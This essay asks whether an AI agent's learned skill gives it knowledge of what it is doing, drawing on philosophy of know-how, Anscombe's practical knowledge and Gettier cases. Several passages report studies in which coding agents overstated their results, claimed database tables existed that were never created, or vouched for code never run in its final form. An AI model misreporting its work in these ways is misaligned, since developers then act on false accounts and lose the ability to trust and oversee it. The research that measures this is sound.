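# Whether an AI System's Learned Skill Gives It Knowledge of What It Is Doing

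## What the question asks

An AI system that has learned to do something well can often produce sentences about what it is doing. Whether those sentences express knowledge is partly a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, and partly one for researchers who experiment on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. Suppose a developer asks one to repair a failing test. The program's date parser, a function that converts written dates into a form the program can compute with, reads 03/04 as the fourth of March, but the test expects the third of April. The agent opens the file, starts to change the function and writes, "I am fixing the date parser." A minute later the test passes.

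This agent does the task well, and its sentence about what it is doing is true. The question is whether it also knows what it is doing. A bystander can check the work by running the test and check the sentence by looking at the edit, but neither check settles whether the agent knows.

### Skill and true reports without knowledge

A tool can have a skill without using language. Some repair tools simply try one edit after another until a test passes, and a good one might repair parsers in many different programs. It would then have a competence, a lasting ability to do a kind of task well across varied circumstances. But few people would say that it knows it is fixing a date parser.

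In another case, the agent has language and describes its action truly, but it copies the description from the title of the developer's request, "Fix the date parser". The description is true because the agent happens to be doing what the title says. It would have written the same words while editing the wrong file or deleting the test. If the agent would give the same account whatever it was doing, that account doesn't look like knowledge of its action.

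In practice, too, an agent's report may not match its work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied real conversations between developers and coding agents. In one, the agent created four new to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, when the correct total was 10. In another, the agent added calls meant to create missing database tables and wrote that the tables would now exist. But its routine discarded every instruction because each one began with a comment, and the agent found this out only after the user ran into the same errors and challenged it. An agent can also report accurately on a job it has failed to finish.

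Of 435 reports that Yang and colleagues sampled, 37.24% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the agent's records established. That figure is easy to over-read. It counts reports, and the reports they used to test a detector contained nearly six checkable claims each, so an agent can fail on one claim and be right about the rest. The kind of error matters as well. In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then withdrawn, 69.3% overstated what the work achieved, while only 13 claims misstated what the agent had done or when. (Users probably notice a broken program sooner than a misdescribed edit, so the second number may be too low.)

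If the agent's change leaves the fault in place, the agent is editing the date parser without fixing it. Philosophers say that someone can know what she is doing under one description and not under another. An agent might likewise be right about its edits and wrong about nearly everything they accomplish.

Blatant false reports look rarer. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a test in which 14 agent set-ups worked in small repositories, each with a shortcut that made the job look finished when it wasn't. In 12 runs, most set-ups never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done. But the tasks were short, and the scoring used counts and fixed lists of phrases, which would miss many of the subtler overstatements that Yang and colleagues found by reading.

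### How a language model is trained and run

A language model that writes a sentence like "I am fixing the date parser" is a neural network, made of layers of simple, connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that is set during training and stays fixed afterward. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies a simple function and passes the result on. The numbers that the units compute while processing a particular input are called activations, and they differ from input to input.

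Training sets the weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two stages. In pretraining, the network receives text from websites, books and computer code, often trillions of words, and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). After each attempt, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the prediction would have been better. The pretrained network continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers fine-tune it by training it further on a narrower set of examples, first on requests paired with good responses, then on responses that people have ranked.

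The agent's skill at repairing parsers and its habit of announcing repairs both come from this process. Programmers often write sentences like "I am fixing the date parser," mostly when they are fixing date parsers. A model could learn from their text which sentence fits which situation, but it is a separate question whether it would learn anything about itself by doing so.

Once trained, the model writes one token at a time. Each new token joins the input from which the model predicts the next one. A coding agent wraps this in a larger loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how that loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The surrounding program sends the model a prompt, and the model responds with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command to list files. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the output to the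 prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for".

By then, the agent's input contains a transcript of its commands and their results. The transcript may be incomplete, because Codex replaces a conversation that grows too long with a shorter list of items that represents it. Still, an outsider with the same transcript could often write the same closing message. So a true closing message is no evidence of privileged access, meaning a route to facts about oneself that an equally informed outsider lacks. The present-tense sentence is a little different. If the agent writes "I am fixing the date parser" before its first edit, its input contains no edit to support the sentence, though it does contain the developer's request and any plan the model has already written.

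The claim that a system of this kind only predicts words isn't enough to show that it can't know anything about itself. Millière and Buckner call that inference the redescription fallacy. It leaves out fine-tuning, which trains the model for other ends, and it treats the training objective as a full description of what the system does.

### What a self-report can be about

A self-report is a statement a system makes about its own actions, dispositions or internal states. The coding agent could make all three kinds. "I am fixing the date parser" is about a present action. "I run the tests before I call a job finished" is about a lasting disposition. "I found the fault by comparing the two date formats" is about the computation that produced the edit.

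Different facts make these sentences true. The sentence about the parser can be checked by reading the edit, while the one about running tests requires observing many sessions, preferably varied ones. No number of sessions would be enough on its own to check the sentence about comparing formats, because quite different computations can produce the same edit. Researchers also have to examine the activations, in two steps. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with grammar. To find out if a model tracks whether a subject is singular or plural, researchers train a small classifier to predict which it is from the activations. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present, but the model might not use it. So they then erase that information and check whether the model starts to get its verbs wrong.

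Success with one kind of report is therefore weak evidence of success with another. An agent with a full transcript in its input might describe its actions almost perfectly but have no evidence about its habits, since one session doesn't show how often it does something across thousands. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how often they would, for example, cave in to pushback or misuse a tool, and compared the predictions with measured behaviour on nine evaluations. A model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour no better than answers about "capable AI agents in general" or other models' answers about themselves. This is evidence against privileged access to dispositions, but it leaves open whether a model can tell which file it is editing.

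Many current models write a chain of thought, or reasoning text, before they answer, but this text may not show how the model reached its answer. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the validity of the reasoning had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was right, and in which models even did better after training on nonsensical reasoning. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly distinguishes between behaviour, internal representations and mechanisms, and treats self-reports as weak evidence. That seems a sensible default for claims about mechanism, but it is probably too pessimistic for claims about which file the agent has just changed.

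### Why a true report is not yet knowledge

The agent that copied its sentence from the request got it right by luck, and philosophers broadly agree that this kind of luck rules out knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* traces this idea through several writers, starting with Bertrand Russell in 1912. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives a simple example. William flips a coin and feels sure, for no reason, that it will land tails. It does land tails, so his belief was true, but he didn't know it.

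An obvious repair is to add justification, so that a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that these conditions are not enough. In his example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job and, without realising it, he too has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge, because his evidence is about Jones's coins and his own coins make the belief true.

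The coding agent can be in the same position. Suppose a fault in the surrounding program gives it the transcript of someone else's session, in which another copy of the model repaired a date parser. The agent mistakes the transcript for its own and writes "I am fixing the date parser". The sentence happens to be true, because the agent is also fixing a date parser. A transcript is normally an excellent basis for such a sentence, but this one has no connection with what the agent is doing.

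A similar case appears in *AgentSWE* (2026), which compared the final reports of agents that build other agents with logs of what they had done. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reported that its finished program produced the required output on both development cases, but the finished file differed from every version the model had run. The file may have worked anyway, in which case the report was true but the evidence for it came from a different version. In four of the six unsupported reports in that part of the study, an agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form.

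The discussion so far may seem to assume that language models have beliefs, which philosophers dispute. Millière and Buckner survey the range of views. Some philosophers accept that models have internal representations but doubt that these are beliefs, because a model's answers shift with the wording of the prompt. Others argue that if a system answers questions, as everyone says these systems do, then it has the beliefs and intentions that answering requires. The dispute matters less if knowledge does not require belief, as Colin Radford argued in 1966. In his example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, a man named Albert thinks he is guessing in a history quiz but gets most of the answers right. Radford held that Albert knows the dates, because he once learned them, but does not believe his own answers. Many philosophers dispute one or the other of these claims. Either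 way, doubting that machines have beliefs does not by itself settle whether they have knowledge.

### Where the knowledge could come from

If the copied sentence fails to be knowledge because it is true only by luck, then knowledge of one's own action needs a source that connects the action with the account of it. The literature contains three candidates.

One is know-how. Someone who knows how to repair a parser, and is repairing one on purpose, may know what she is doing in doing it, without having to watch herself. This is the idea behind G. E. M. Anscombe's notion of practical knowledge, which Campbell, in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, describes as a person's knowledge of what she is intentionally doing. Anscombe held that whoever does something intentionally knows that she is doing it. Donald Davidson disputed this, as Özaltun (2016) recounts in *Practical Knowledge of What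 Happens*.

Another is reliable detection, meaning that the agent has some process that registers what it is doing and usually gets it right. Reliabilists count a true belief as knowledge if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, so for them this would be enough, even if the agent could not explain how the process works. The copied sentence fails this test because copying a title is not a reliable way to find out what one is doing.

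The remaining candidate is deciding for reasons. A person who has weighed whether to change the parser or the test, and has chosen the parser, doesn't need to look for evidence of what she is doing. Rationalists about self-knowledge build on this idea. They say we know our own attitudes by forming them through reasoning rather than by observing them. Whether this applies to the coding agent depends on whether it decides anything in the relevant sense. Millière and Buckner report one philosopher's proposal that a system is an agent if it can learn to select outputs that serve a goal over several steps, a standard that many of today's systems arguably meet. They also report that the same philosopher sets a stricter standard for having desires, which most of these systems don't meet because designers specify their goals.

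The candidates also differ in which self-reports they could support. An agent might know what it is doing, and perhaps what it will do next, by deciding to fix the parser. It could hardly know its activations this way, since no system chooses those by weighing reasons. If a model knows anything about its own computation, it must have detected or inferred it.

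## What it takes to know how to do something

Know-how can give an agent knowledge of its own actions only if the agent has know-how. Some coding agents can repair a date parser, but whether they know how to repair one depends on what know-how is, which philosophers have debated since Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949).

Ryle attacked the view that knowing how to do something is a matter of knowing facts about it, which he called the "intellectualist legend". Philosophers now call that view intellectualism and its denial anti-intellectualism. Ryle pointed out that merely hearing a list of truths would not turn a stupid player into a clever one. He thought the cleverness was in the play itself. Bengson and Moffett (2011), in *Two Conceptions of Mind and Action*, quote his aim of showing that many activities "directly display qualities of mind" without being intellectual operations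 or their effects.

### The regress argument

Ryle's best-known argument is that intellectualism would make it impossible ever to start doing anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs it from three premises:

1. Whoever does something uses her know-how in doing it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some fact.
3. To use her knowledge of a fact, a person must contemplate that fact.

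Suppose a programmer fixes a parser. By the first premise, she uses her know-how, and by the second, this means using her knowledge of some fact, perhaps that swapping the day and the month will fix it. By the third, she must contemplate that fact. But contemplating is also something she does, so she needs to know how to do it. That requires knowing another fact, which she must also contemplate, and so on without end, so she could never fix the parser. Since programmers do fix parsers, at least one premise is false, and Ryle rejected the second.

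Stanley and Williamson, following Carl Ginet, faulted the first premise. In Ryle's own example, a clown who tumbles on purpose uses knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who trips does not. So the premise is plausible only for intentional actions, and contemplating a fact need not be intentional. A driver who brakes at a red light uses her knowledge that the light is red without setting out to think about it. If her thought isn't an intentional action, she needs no further know-how to have it, and the regress stops. Ginet also rejected the third premise, because people open doors by turning the knob without bringing to mind any fact about knobs.

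Later writers have rebuilt the argument around intelligence. Remembering to check the blind spot when reversing is intelligent, though nobody remembers on purpose. If every intelligent performance draws on know-how, and using the right fact at the right moment is an intelligent performance, then the regress returns. Intellectualists can answer that such a performance is intelligent only in that it is evidence of know-how, just as a tree's rings are evidence of its age but are not guided by it. This answer is less convincing than the earlier one, because picking the relevant fact out of thousands seems to be a large part of skill.

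A coding agent makes Ryle's worry unusually concrete because it often writes out facts before it acts. It doesn't write out a further thought before each word of that text, and at some point the network has to produce the next word without one. An intellectualist can accept this, as long as knowledge of a fact can guide action without the agent first putting it into words.

### Knowing a way to do it

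In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism with an argument from grammar. Someone who knows where to see a film knows an answer to "Where can I see one?" Likewise, someone who knows how to make an espresso knows an answer to "How could I make one?" On their account, a person knows how to do A if, for some way *w*, she knows that *w* is a way for her to do A. She needn't be able to describe *w*. It may be enough that she can think "this is a way".

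The grammatical argument for intellectualism is weaker than it looks. In French, "Marie knows how to swim" is "Marie sait nager", which has no word for "how". Pavese, in *Skill in Epistemology II*, defends the argument against examples like this one but thinks the best case for intellectualism isn't linguistic.

A harder problem is that someone can know of a way to do a thing and still be unable to do it. Suppose a learner is watching a swimmer, and her instructor tells her, "That is a way you could swim too." She believes the instructor, who is right. She now knows that this way of swimming is a way for her to swim, but she might still drown if she fell into the pool.

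Stanley and Williamson reply that the learner knows the right fact but doesn't grasp it in the right way. They compare her to John, who sees a man with burning trousers in what he takes to be a window but is actually a mirror. John correctly believes that the man's trousers are on fire, but he doesn't realize that he is the man. Similarly, the learner thinks of swimming as "what that person is doing". On their view, to know how to swim she must grasp the way of swimming under what they call a practical mode of presentation.

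Critics found this obscure, and one of them, John Koethe, suspected that it reintroduced know-how under another name. Stanley later tried to do without it. He suggested that the learner knows only how she could swim after training, but needs to know how she could swim in her present physical state. Ephraim Glick's case of Mary is a problem for that suggestion. Mary is a skilled swimmer who has lost her memory of how she swims. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that this is how she can swim in her present state, but it still seems that she would drown.

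In earlier work described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pavese proposed modelling practical grasp on a computer program. A program breaks a task into operations that the system can already execute and combines them in ways it can also execute. "Fix the parser" might become "find the function, swap the day and the month, run the test". An experienced programmer can carry out each of those steps, but a beginner may need smaller ones. If the instructions still contain a step she can't perform, she doesn't yet grasp the method practically. The learner at the pool has only the instruction "do that", which she can't execute.

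A running program doesn't necessarily know how to do what it does. A pocket calculator, for example, executes instructions for division. On Pavese's view, someone who knows how to do a task also knows that the method is a way for her to do it, and a calculator doesn't seem to know this.

The proposal also makes ability part of know-how, which early intellectualists had wanted to avoid. Their favourite example was Pat, a ski instructor who has taught complex stunts for twenty years but has never been able to do them. When Bengson, Moffett and Wright put the case to 190 people in 2009, 81% judged that Pat knows how to do the stunts but can't do them. Barker (2024) argues in *Knowing How and Being Able* that these people were probably right but were using "knows how" in another sense, in which Pat knows how *one* does the stunts. If arthritis stops him, no way of doing them is a way for *him*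 to do them. If his broken skis are all that stops him, he still has the ability. A chatbot that gives good swimming lessons is at best in Pat's position. A coding agent is better placed, since it can carry out the repairs itself.

### Why dependable success isn't enough

Most people on both sides now accept that ability alone does not amount to know-how. Katherine Hawley's case of Susie (2003) is the standard illustration. Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks that smoking will do it. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but whenever Susie smokes, she taps on her cigarette packet without noticing, and the tapping annoys him. So Susie annoys Joe whenever she tries to, yet she doesn't know how to annoy him. If she smoked without the packet, she would fail to annoy him and wouldn't know why.

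David Carr's example, which Pavese retells, shows another way that ability differs from know-how. Someone can perform a series of arm movements that happens to spell out Gray's "Elegy" in semaphore. She is able to produce the poem, but if she can't recognise it in the movements, she doesn't know how to perform it in semaphore. A person can therefore know how to do something under one description but not under another, just as she can intend it under one but not another.

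The usual explanation of Susie's case is that she can't annoy Joe *intentionally*, because the tapping that annoys him isn't part of what she intends to do. Philosophers on both sides agree that if someone does something intentionally, she knows how to do it. Many, including Hawley and Kieran Setiya, add that someone knows how to do something exactly when she can do it intentionally.

Others require guidance or flexibility. Setiya holds that to know how to do something is to be disposed to act under the guidance of one's intention. Löwenstein holds that the guidance comes from an understanding of the activity. Waights Hickman requires the agent to notice the features of a situation that are relevant to what she knows and to adjust her use of that knowledge accordingly. Susie fails this requirement too, because nothing she notices about Joe would lead her to tap more or less.

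Intellectualists think these additions support their view. On many accounts, doing something intentionally requires a plan, and a plan involves beliefs about which means will work. True belief may not be enough. Gibbons (2001) argues that someone who cuts the right wire by luck doesn't defuse the bomb intentionally, presumably because she didn't know it was the right one. If so, intentional action requires knowledge of facts. Setiya offers a counterexample for very simple actions. A man whose paralysed hand has healed, but who doesn't believe it has, may still try to clench his fist and do it intentionally. Pavese replies that he needs only some confidence that he will succeed, and that such confidence can amount to knowledge.

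Know-how may also be compatible with a kind of luck that rules out ordinary knowledge. In a case from Yuri Cath, Charlie learns to change a light bulb from a book whose author, out of spite, made the instructions on every other page misleading. Charlie's belief about how to change a bulb is true by luck, as in Gettier's cases, but Cath thinks Charlie still knows how to do it. Not everyone shares this intuition, but if Cath is right, a network could know how to do something even if the text it learned from was right only by chance.

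### Degrees and practice

Ryle also argued from the way people learn. A person can learn a fact in a moment, but she learns to swim gradually, and she can know how to swim partly, or better than someone else. He concluded that know-how, unlike knowledge of facts, comes in degrees.

Pavese replies that other kinds of knowledge also come in degrees. Someone can partly know who came to a party, by knowing some of the names, or can know a better answer than her neighbour does. Likewise, partly knowing how to swim might be knowing part of a practical answer to the question of how to swim. Practice would still be necessary, because a practical grasp of each part takes time to acquire.

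The way networks learn gives this reply some support. Networks learn facts as gradually as skills during pretraining, so gradual learning doesn't distinguish skills from facts. But a prompt can supply a fact at once.

Some opponents of intellectualism cite the patient HM, whom Milner described in 1962, because his skill at a task improved although he retained no new facts about how to do it. After brain surgery for epilepsy, HM could form no new memories of facts or events, but over ten trials he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. However, he couldn't begin a trial until someone had told him again what the task was, and intellectualists take this to show that his performance depended partly on factual knowledge. Similarly, a coding agent normally has no record of the training that gave it its skill, and it needs a prompt to tell it what to do.

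### Whether trained networks have know-how

On the least demanding view, know-how is simply an ability or a bundle of dispositions, and a network that repairs parsers across many programs has it. AI researchers have long talked this way. According to *A Logic of Knowing How* (2015), the field often treats "procedural knowledge", such as how to get out of a maze or win a game, as a synonym for know-how. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul grant language models "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a set of abilities, and ask how it relates to the "worldly" knowledge that people have. This is a reasonable name for something these systems do have. But by a standard based only on abilities, Susie would have know-how too.

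Carr's point about descriptions rules out some easy claims about what a system knows how to do. DQN, a program DeepMind built to play old Atari games such as Space Invaders, "doesn't know how to repel an invasion" (London Review of Books, 2016). It could score points, which a human onlooker could describe as defeating the aliens. A coding agent has a better claim to know how to repair a parser under that description, because it can find out what the parser is for, recognise when a repair has worked and tell a repair from a change that only makes the test pass. An agent that couldn't tell these apart might know only how to make tests pass.

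Some sceptics also require the ability to explain the skill. *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?* (2017), a post from the research group Responsible Intelligent Systems, doubted that DeepMind's Go program knew how to play, because whatever it had learned was entirely implicit and it couldn't communicate it. This requirement is too strict. Many skilled people can't explain how they do what they do, and knowing how to perform a task is different from knowing how to explain the performance. Stanley's example is a punch-drunk boxer who knows how to fight a southpaw but can only act out a few moves and say, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw."

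Smith (2024), in *LLMs and practical knowledge*, follows the philosopher Michael Polanyi in describing know-how as tacit knowledge that people show in their actions and can't fully put into rules. They learn it by doing, in personal contact with someone who already has it. Smith infers that AI models built on a purely discursive picture of knowledge won't come close to it. His argument is strong against a program that follows rules its designers wrote down, but much weaker against a trained network, because nobody wrote the network's skill down as rules either. His case against the network then depends on the claim that learning by doing requires a human teacher and a shared practice, which he doesn't show.

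A harder test is whether knowledge guides action. A coding agent that runs a test, sees it fail and changes its next edit seems to adjust its actions to the situation. Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, grants that we may attribute knowledge to chatbots because they often answer correctly. But he denies that they base their conversational behaviour on this knowledge, and he thinks more training won't help because the core training technique doesn't allow the connection to form. This looks too strong as a claim about everything inside a model, since erasure experiments like the one on grammar could show that a model uses a particular piece of information. His claim is more convincing when a model states a principle and then ignores it. For example, an agent may correctly explain that one should run the final version of a program before vouching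 for it, and then vouch for code it never ran.

For intellectualists, a network also has to know that a certain way of doing the task is a way for it to do the task. Whether it knows this depends on what its internal states represent. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. His definition requires, roughly, that one internal state be causally responsible for a whole family of related performances, whereas a lookup table would have a separate entry for each. Davies denied that neural networks could meet this definition, but Budding replies that certain features of language models' architecture do. If she is right, a model could have more than a store of separate responses, but that alone would not show that it knows that a certain way of fixing parsers is a way for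 it to fix them.

In *Knowing That as Knowing How*, Piccinini and Hetherington hold that knowing a fact is itself a kind of know-how: knowing how to represent the fact, ground the representation in the fact, and use the representation to guide action. Their account is about brains, and it requires representations whose content the system has acquired on its own, not content assigned by users. Brains acquire such content by acting on their surroundings and getting constant feedback. A network that has only read text fits this description poorly. One that has also learned from the results of its own edits fits it better, though its feedback comes from a much narrower world than an animal's.

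In *LLMs don't know anything*, a reply to Yildirim and Paul, Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024) deny that language models have any knowledge. They write that a map doesn't know the way home and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic, and they argue that language models are likewise tools people use for their own purposes. In their view, the models perform our tasks and none of their own, or more accurately do nothing at all, so they are in no position to know anything.

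Goddu and colleagues hold that no amount of predicting from observed patterns gives an understanding of what it is to make something happen. Someone who sees green, yellow and red lights repeat in sequence on a wall can predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside makes the pattern, or what would change it. This is a fair objection to inferring causal understanding from fluent text. It applies less clearly to an agent that edits a function, reruns the test and gets a different result, because that agent intervenes as well as observes. Goddu and colleagues could answer that the agent is still doing our task rather than its own, but an employee who fixes a parser because her manager asked her to is also doing someone else's task, and she does it intentionally. To support the comparison with a tool, they would need a reason to think that the agent has no aims at all,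 including aims it takes on from others.

People say that ants know how to carry food back to the nest, which raises the same difficulty. John McDowell's writing suggests a reply that behaviour can be directed at a goal, as human action is, without coming from the same kind of state. This reply also applies to networks. Human skill is open to rational revision, in that a person who sees a reason to act differently can change what she does. A coding agent will often change its approach when a user gives it a reason. It is hard to tell from the outside whether it does so because it takes the reason to be a good one or because its training made that response likely, and both might be true.

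The dispute between intellectualists and their opponents therefore does little to settle whether an AI system has know-how. If a coding agent repairs parsers intentionally, both sides will say that it knows how to repair them and disagree only about whether this know-how is knowledge of facts. If it does nothing intentionally, it fails the condition that many on both sides use to explain what Susie lacks, however often its tests pass. Someone who wants to credit the agent with know-how anyway would have to explain Susie's case without appealing to intention, perhaps by pointing out that her success doesn't depend on anything she tracks, whereas the agent's depends on the test results it reads.

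## How know-how could yield knowledge of one's own action

Someone can know how to whistle without knowing whether she is whistling now, since she keeps the know-how even when she is asleep. Likewise, if a coding agent knows how to repair a date parser, that alone doesn't mean it knows when it is repairing one. Something has to connect the know-how with the present action, and the main proposals for what that could be go back to Anscombe's *Intention* (1957).

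### Anscombe's account

Suppose you ask a man why he is sawing a plank, and he sincerely replies that he didn't know he was. Then he can't have been sawing it intentionally. Anscombe took examples like this to suggest that acting intentionally requires knowing what one is doing, and she made two claims about that knowledge.

Anscombe claimed that a person's knowledge of her own intentional action doesn't come from observation. Russell illustrates this in *Acting as a Reason* with someone who accidentally calls a friend by sitting on her phone. When she hears it ringing, she discovers that she is calling somebody, but the discovery doesn't make the call intentional. A person who calls on purpose doesn't have to discover that she is calling. She may still need her senses to act properly. Campbell points out that looking at the cup can help someone drink her coffee without being her evidence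 that she is drinking it.

Anscombe also claimed, in a phrase from Aquinas, that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". Most knowledge depends on its object. Campbell, for example, knows that the pangolin is endangered because it is endangered. Anscombe called this kind of knowledge speculative. But if Campbell is drinking her coffee intentionally, her doing so intentionally depends on her knowing that she is drinking it. If she drank it without realising, she would still be drinking it, but not intentionally.

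Readers disagree about what Anscombe meant by "cause" here. An efficient cause produces its effect, as a match lights a fire. A formal cause makes a thing the kind of thing it is, as the rules of chess make a position checkmate. Campbell thinks Anscombe meant a formal cause. In the chapter *Practical Knowledge* of his guide to *Intention*, John Schwenkler argues that she meant both. If he is right, the agent's knowledge must help bring about the action as well as make it intentional.

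Practical and speculative knowledge also go wrong in different ways. If Campbell thinks the pangolin is thriving, her judgment is mistaken and she should change it. If she says "I'm drinking my coffee" while drinking from a friend's cup, the mistake is in what she is doing. When her friend points it out, she puts the cup down and picks up her own, rather than just correcting her sentence and carrying on drinking.

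Something similar could happen to a coding agent. Suppose it writes "I am editing the date parser" and then finds that it has opened a file of test data. It could keep editing that file and correct its sentence, as an onlooker would correct a mistaken description, or it could close the file and open the parser. Closing the file would be weak evidence that the agent was using its sentence as a standard for the work, because the developer's request is still in the agent's input and might prompt the same correction by itself.

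Anscombe's best-known example is a man pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone has poisoned the source and told him so, and he is willing to kill the people inside. He is moving his arm up and down, operating the pump, refilling the water supply and poisoning the people in the house. For Anscombe, these are four descriptions of one action, and each gives the reason for the one before it. He is also casting a shadow on a rockery and making the pump click in a rhythm. He may notice the shadow and the clicking, but he learns about them as a bystander would. If nobody had told him about the poison, he would still be poisoning the people in the house, but he wouldn't know it and wouldn't be doing it intentionally.

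A coding agent's work can have just as many descriptions. In a single edit, the agent might be changing two lines, swapping the day and the month, fixing the date parser and corrupting every American customer's invoices. It might know what it is doing under the first three descriptions but not under the fourth.

Near the end of *Intention*, Anscombe connects practical knowledge with skill. She writes that intentional action always presupposes "knowing one's way about" the matters that its description mentions, and that "this knowledge is exercised in the action". The man at the pump has to know his way about pumps, since someone pushing a handle at random on a strange machine could hardly be refilling a cistern on purpose. In a passage that Campbell quotes, Anscombe adds that practical and speculative knowledge can both be present in the same work. A carpenter can say without looking that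 she is making a drawer, but she has to look to say exactly what is happening to the wood.

This gives know-how a role in practical knowledge, but it doesn't explain how exercising a skill could let someone know that she is exercising it now.

### Success that is no accident

Will Small and Ben Wolfson each tried in 2012 to explain how know-how could yield knowledge of one's own action. In *Practical Knowledge and Luminosity*, Piñeros Glasscock sets out a common version of their argument, which starts from what it is for anything to be in progress.

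A stone can be rolling to the bottom of a hill even if someone stops it halfway. But if someone flicks it just hard enough to move it a few centimetres, it isn't rolling to the bottom. To be rolling to the bottom, the stone must be on course to get there unless something interferes, so that its arrival would be no accident.

When a person acts intentionally, her own plan keeps her on course, as the slope and gravity do for a stone rolling downhill. If Ann is walking to the store, her current steps are meant to get her to the corner, where she will turn left and continue to the store. Her plan also determines what counts as interference. A locked door at the store would interfere with a trip to buy milk, but not with a walk for exercise.

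Wolfson uses an example from Davidson to show why success has to come about through the plan. A man who wants to kill someone fires a gun at one person, and somebody else dies of a heart attack on hearing the shot. The man's wish to kill led to a death, but he didn't kill the victim intentionally, because that death wasn't the execution of his plan.

From here the argument runs as follows:

1. If Ann is walking to the store intentionally, she represents what she is doing as something that will get her there unless something interferes.
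2. This representation either is a belief that she is walking to the store or puts her in a position to form that belief.
3. She is in fact walking to the store, so the belief is true.
4. She is carrying out her plan by using her know-how, so it is no accident that what she is doing matches her representation of it.
5. Her belief is therefore true, and not by accident, so it is knowledge.

Small thinks that the representation is itself a belief, while Wolfson seems committed only to the weaker option in step 2. Small also infers that the belief is knowledge because it is true and justified. Gettier's cases show that a justified true belief may not be knowledge, so Piñeros Glasscock restates the argument in terms of accident.

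The argument is attractive because Ann's plan, which she carries out with her know-how, explains both her progress and the truth of her belief about it. The argument would also explain how a coding agent could know that it is fixing the parser before it has changed a line, or even if the session is about to crash. Just as a person can be crossing the road and never reach the other side, the agent can be fixing the parser and never finish, as long as it is on course to do so.

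Piñeros Glasscock accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that the match between an intentional action and the agent's representation of it is no accident. But he denies that this is enough for knowledge, and compares the case to perception. Suppose someone looks across a field at the one real barn among many convincing fakes and says, "That's a barn." Her eyes are working, and she sees the barn because it is there. Yet many philosophers deny that she knows it is a barn, because she could easily have pointed to a fake and said the same thing.

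He then builds a practical version from an example of Anscombe's. A man directs the construction of a building purely by giving orders. He can't see the site and gets no reports, but if his workers obey him, he knows from his orders what is being built. Now suppose that the electrician carries out her orders competently, but all the other workers ignore or botch theirs. Today the director is giving orders to the electrician, and his beliefs about the wiring are true because she does what he says. Piñeros Glasscock argues that he still doesn't know what she is doing, since he would be just as sure about the plumbing and would be wrong.

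Piñeros Glasscock acknowledges that intuitions about the barn case are less secure than philosophers once assumed. The director case is harder to dismiss, and the director's situation is uncomfortably close to a coding agent's. A coding agent issues commands to a program and finds out what they did only if the program reports back. In the case from Yang and colleagues, the agent reported database tables that its routine had never created. If one of its commands had happened to work, the agent's belief about that table would have been no better founded than the director's belief about the wiring. An agent that runs a check after each command is in a much better position.

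Piñeros Glasscock suggests that the will's function may be to give us practical knowledge, just as perception's may be to give us knowledge of our surroundings, though each can fail in bad conditions. If so, know-how can be a source of knowledge of one's actions without guaranteeing it.

Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, attacks the argument at an earlier point. A dancer has mastered a difficult move in practice, but on stage her nerves convince her that she will probably get it wrong. She performs it perfectly. Her success surprises her, but it comes from skill rather than luck, and Kirley thinks it is fully intentional. He objects that Small and Michael Thompson, another defender of Anscombe, tacitly assume that anyone who knows how to do something also knows that they know how. The dancer knows how to perform the move but has lost confidence that she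 does.

Defenders of the argument can answer part of this. The dancer surely knows that she is dancing and attempting the move, and doubts only whether she will succeed. But step 1 requires her to see herself as on course to succeed, which she doubts, so the step seems too strong as it stands. Other critics deny the conclusion itself, using Davidson's case of a man making carbon copies or an argument about actions that fade out too gradually to notice.

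### Knowledge and control

Beddor and Pavese, in *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They begin with control. Ryle's clown, they point out, is in control of his tumbling, while a klutz who trips is not. Their argument has two premises:

1. Whenever someone does something intentionally, she is in control of doing it.
2. Someone is in control of doing something if and only if she knows that she is doing it, and knows this in virtue of exercising her knowledge of how to do it.

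Together these claims entail what they call the Epistemic Condition: whenever someone does something intentionally, she knows that she is doing it, and she has this knowledge in virtue of knowing how to do it. The condition doesn't require her to know that she is doing it *intentionally*. It also allows her knowledge to be implicit, so a skilled athlete needn't be thinking about her movements.

Beddor and Pavese test their theory of control on several cases, including one in which a clown and a klutz both tumble. The klutz may realise in mid-air that he is tumbling, but only the clown knows it by exercising his knowledge of how to tumble.

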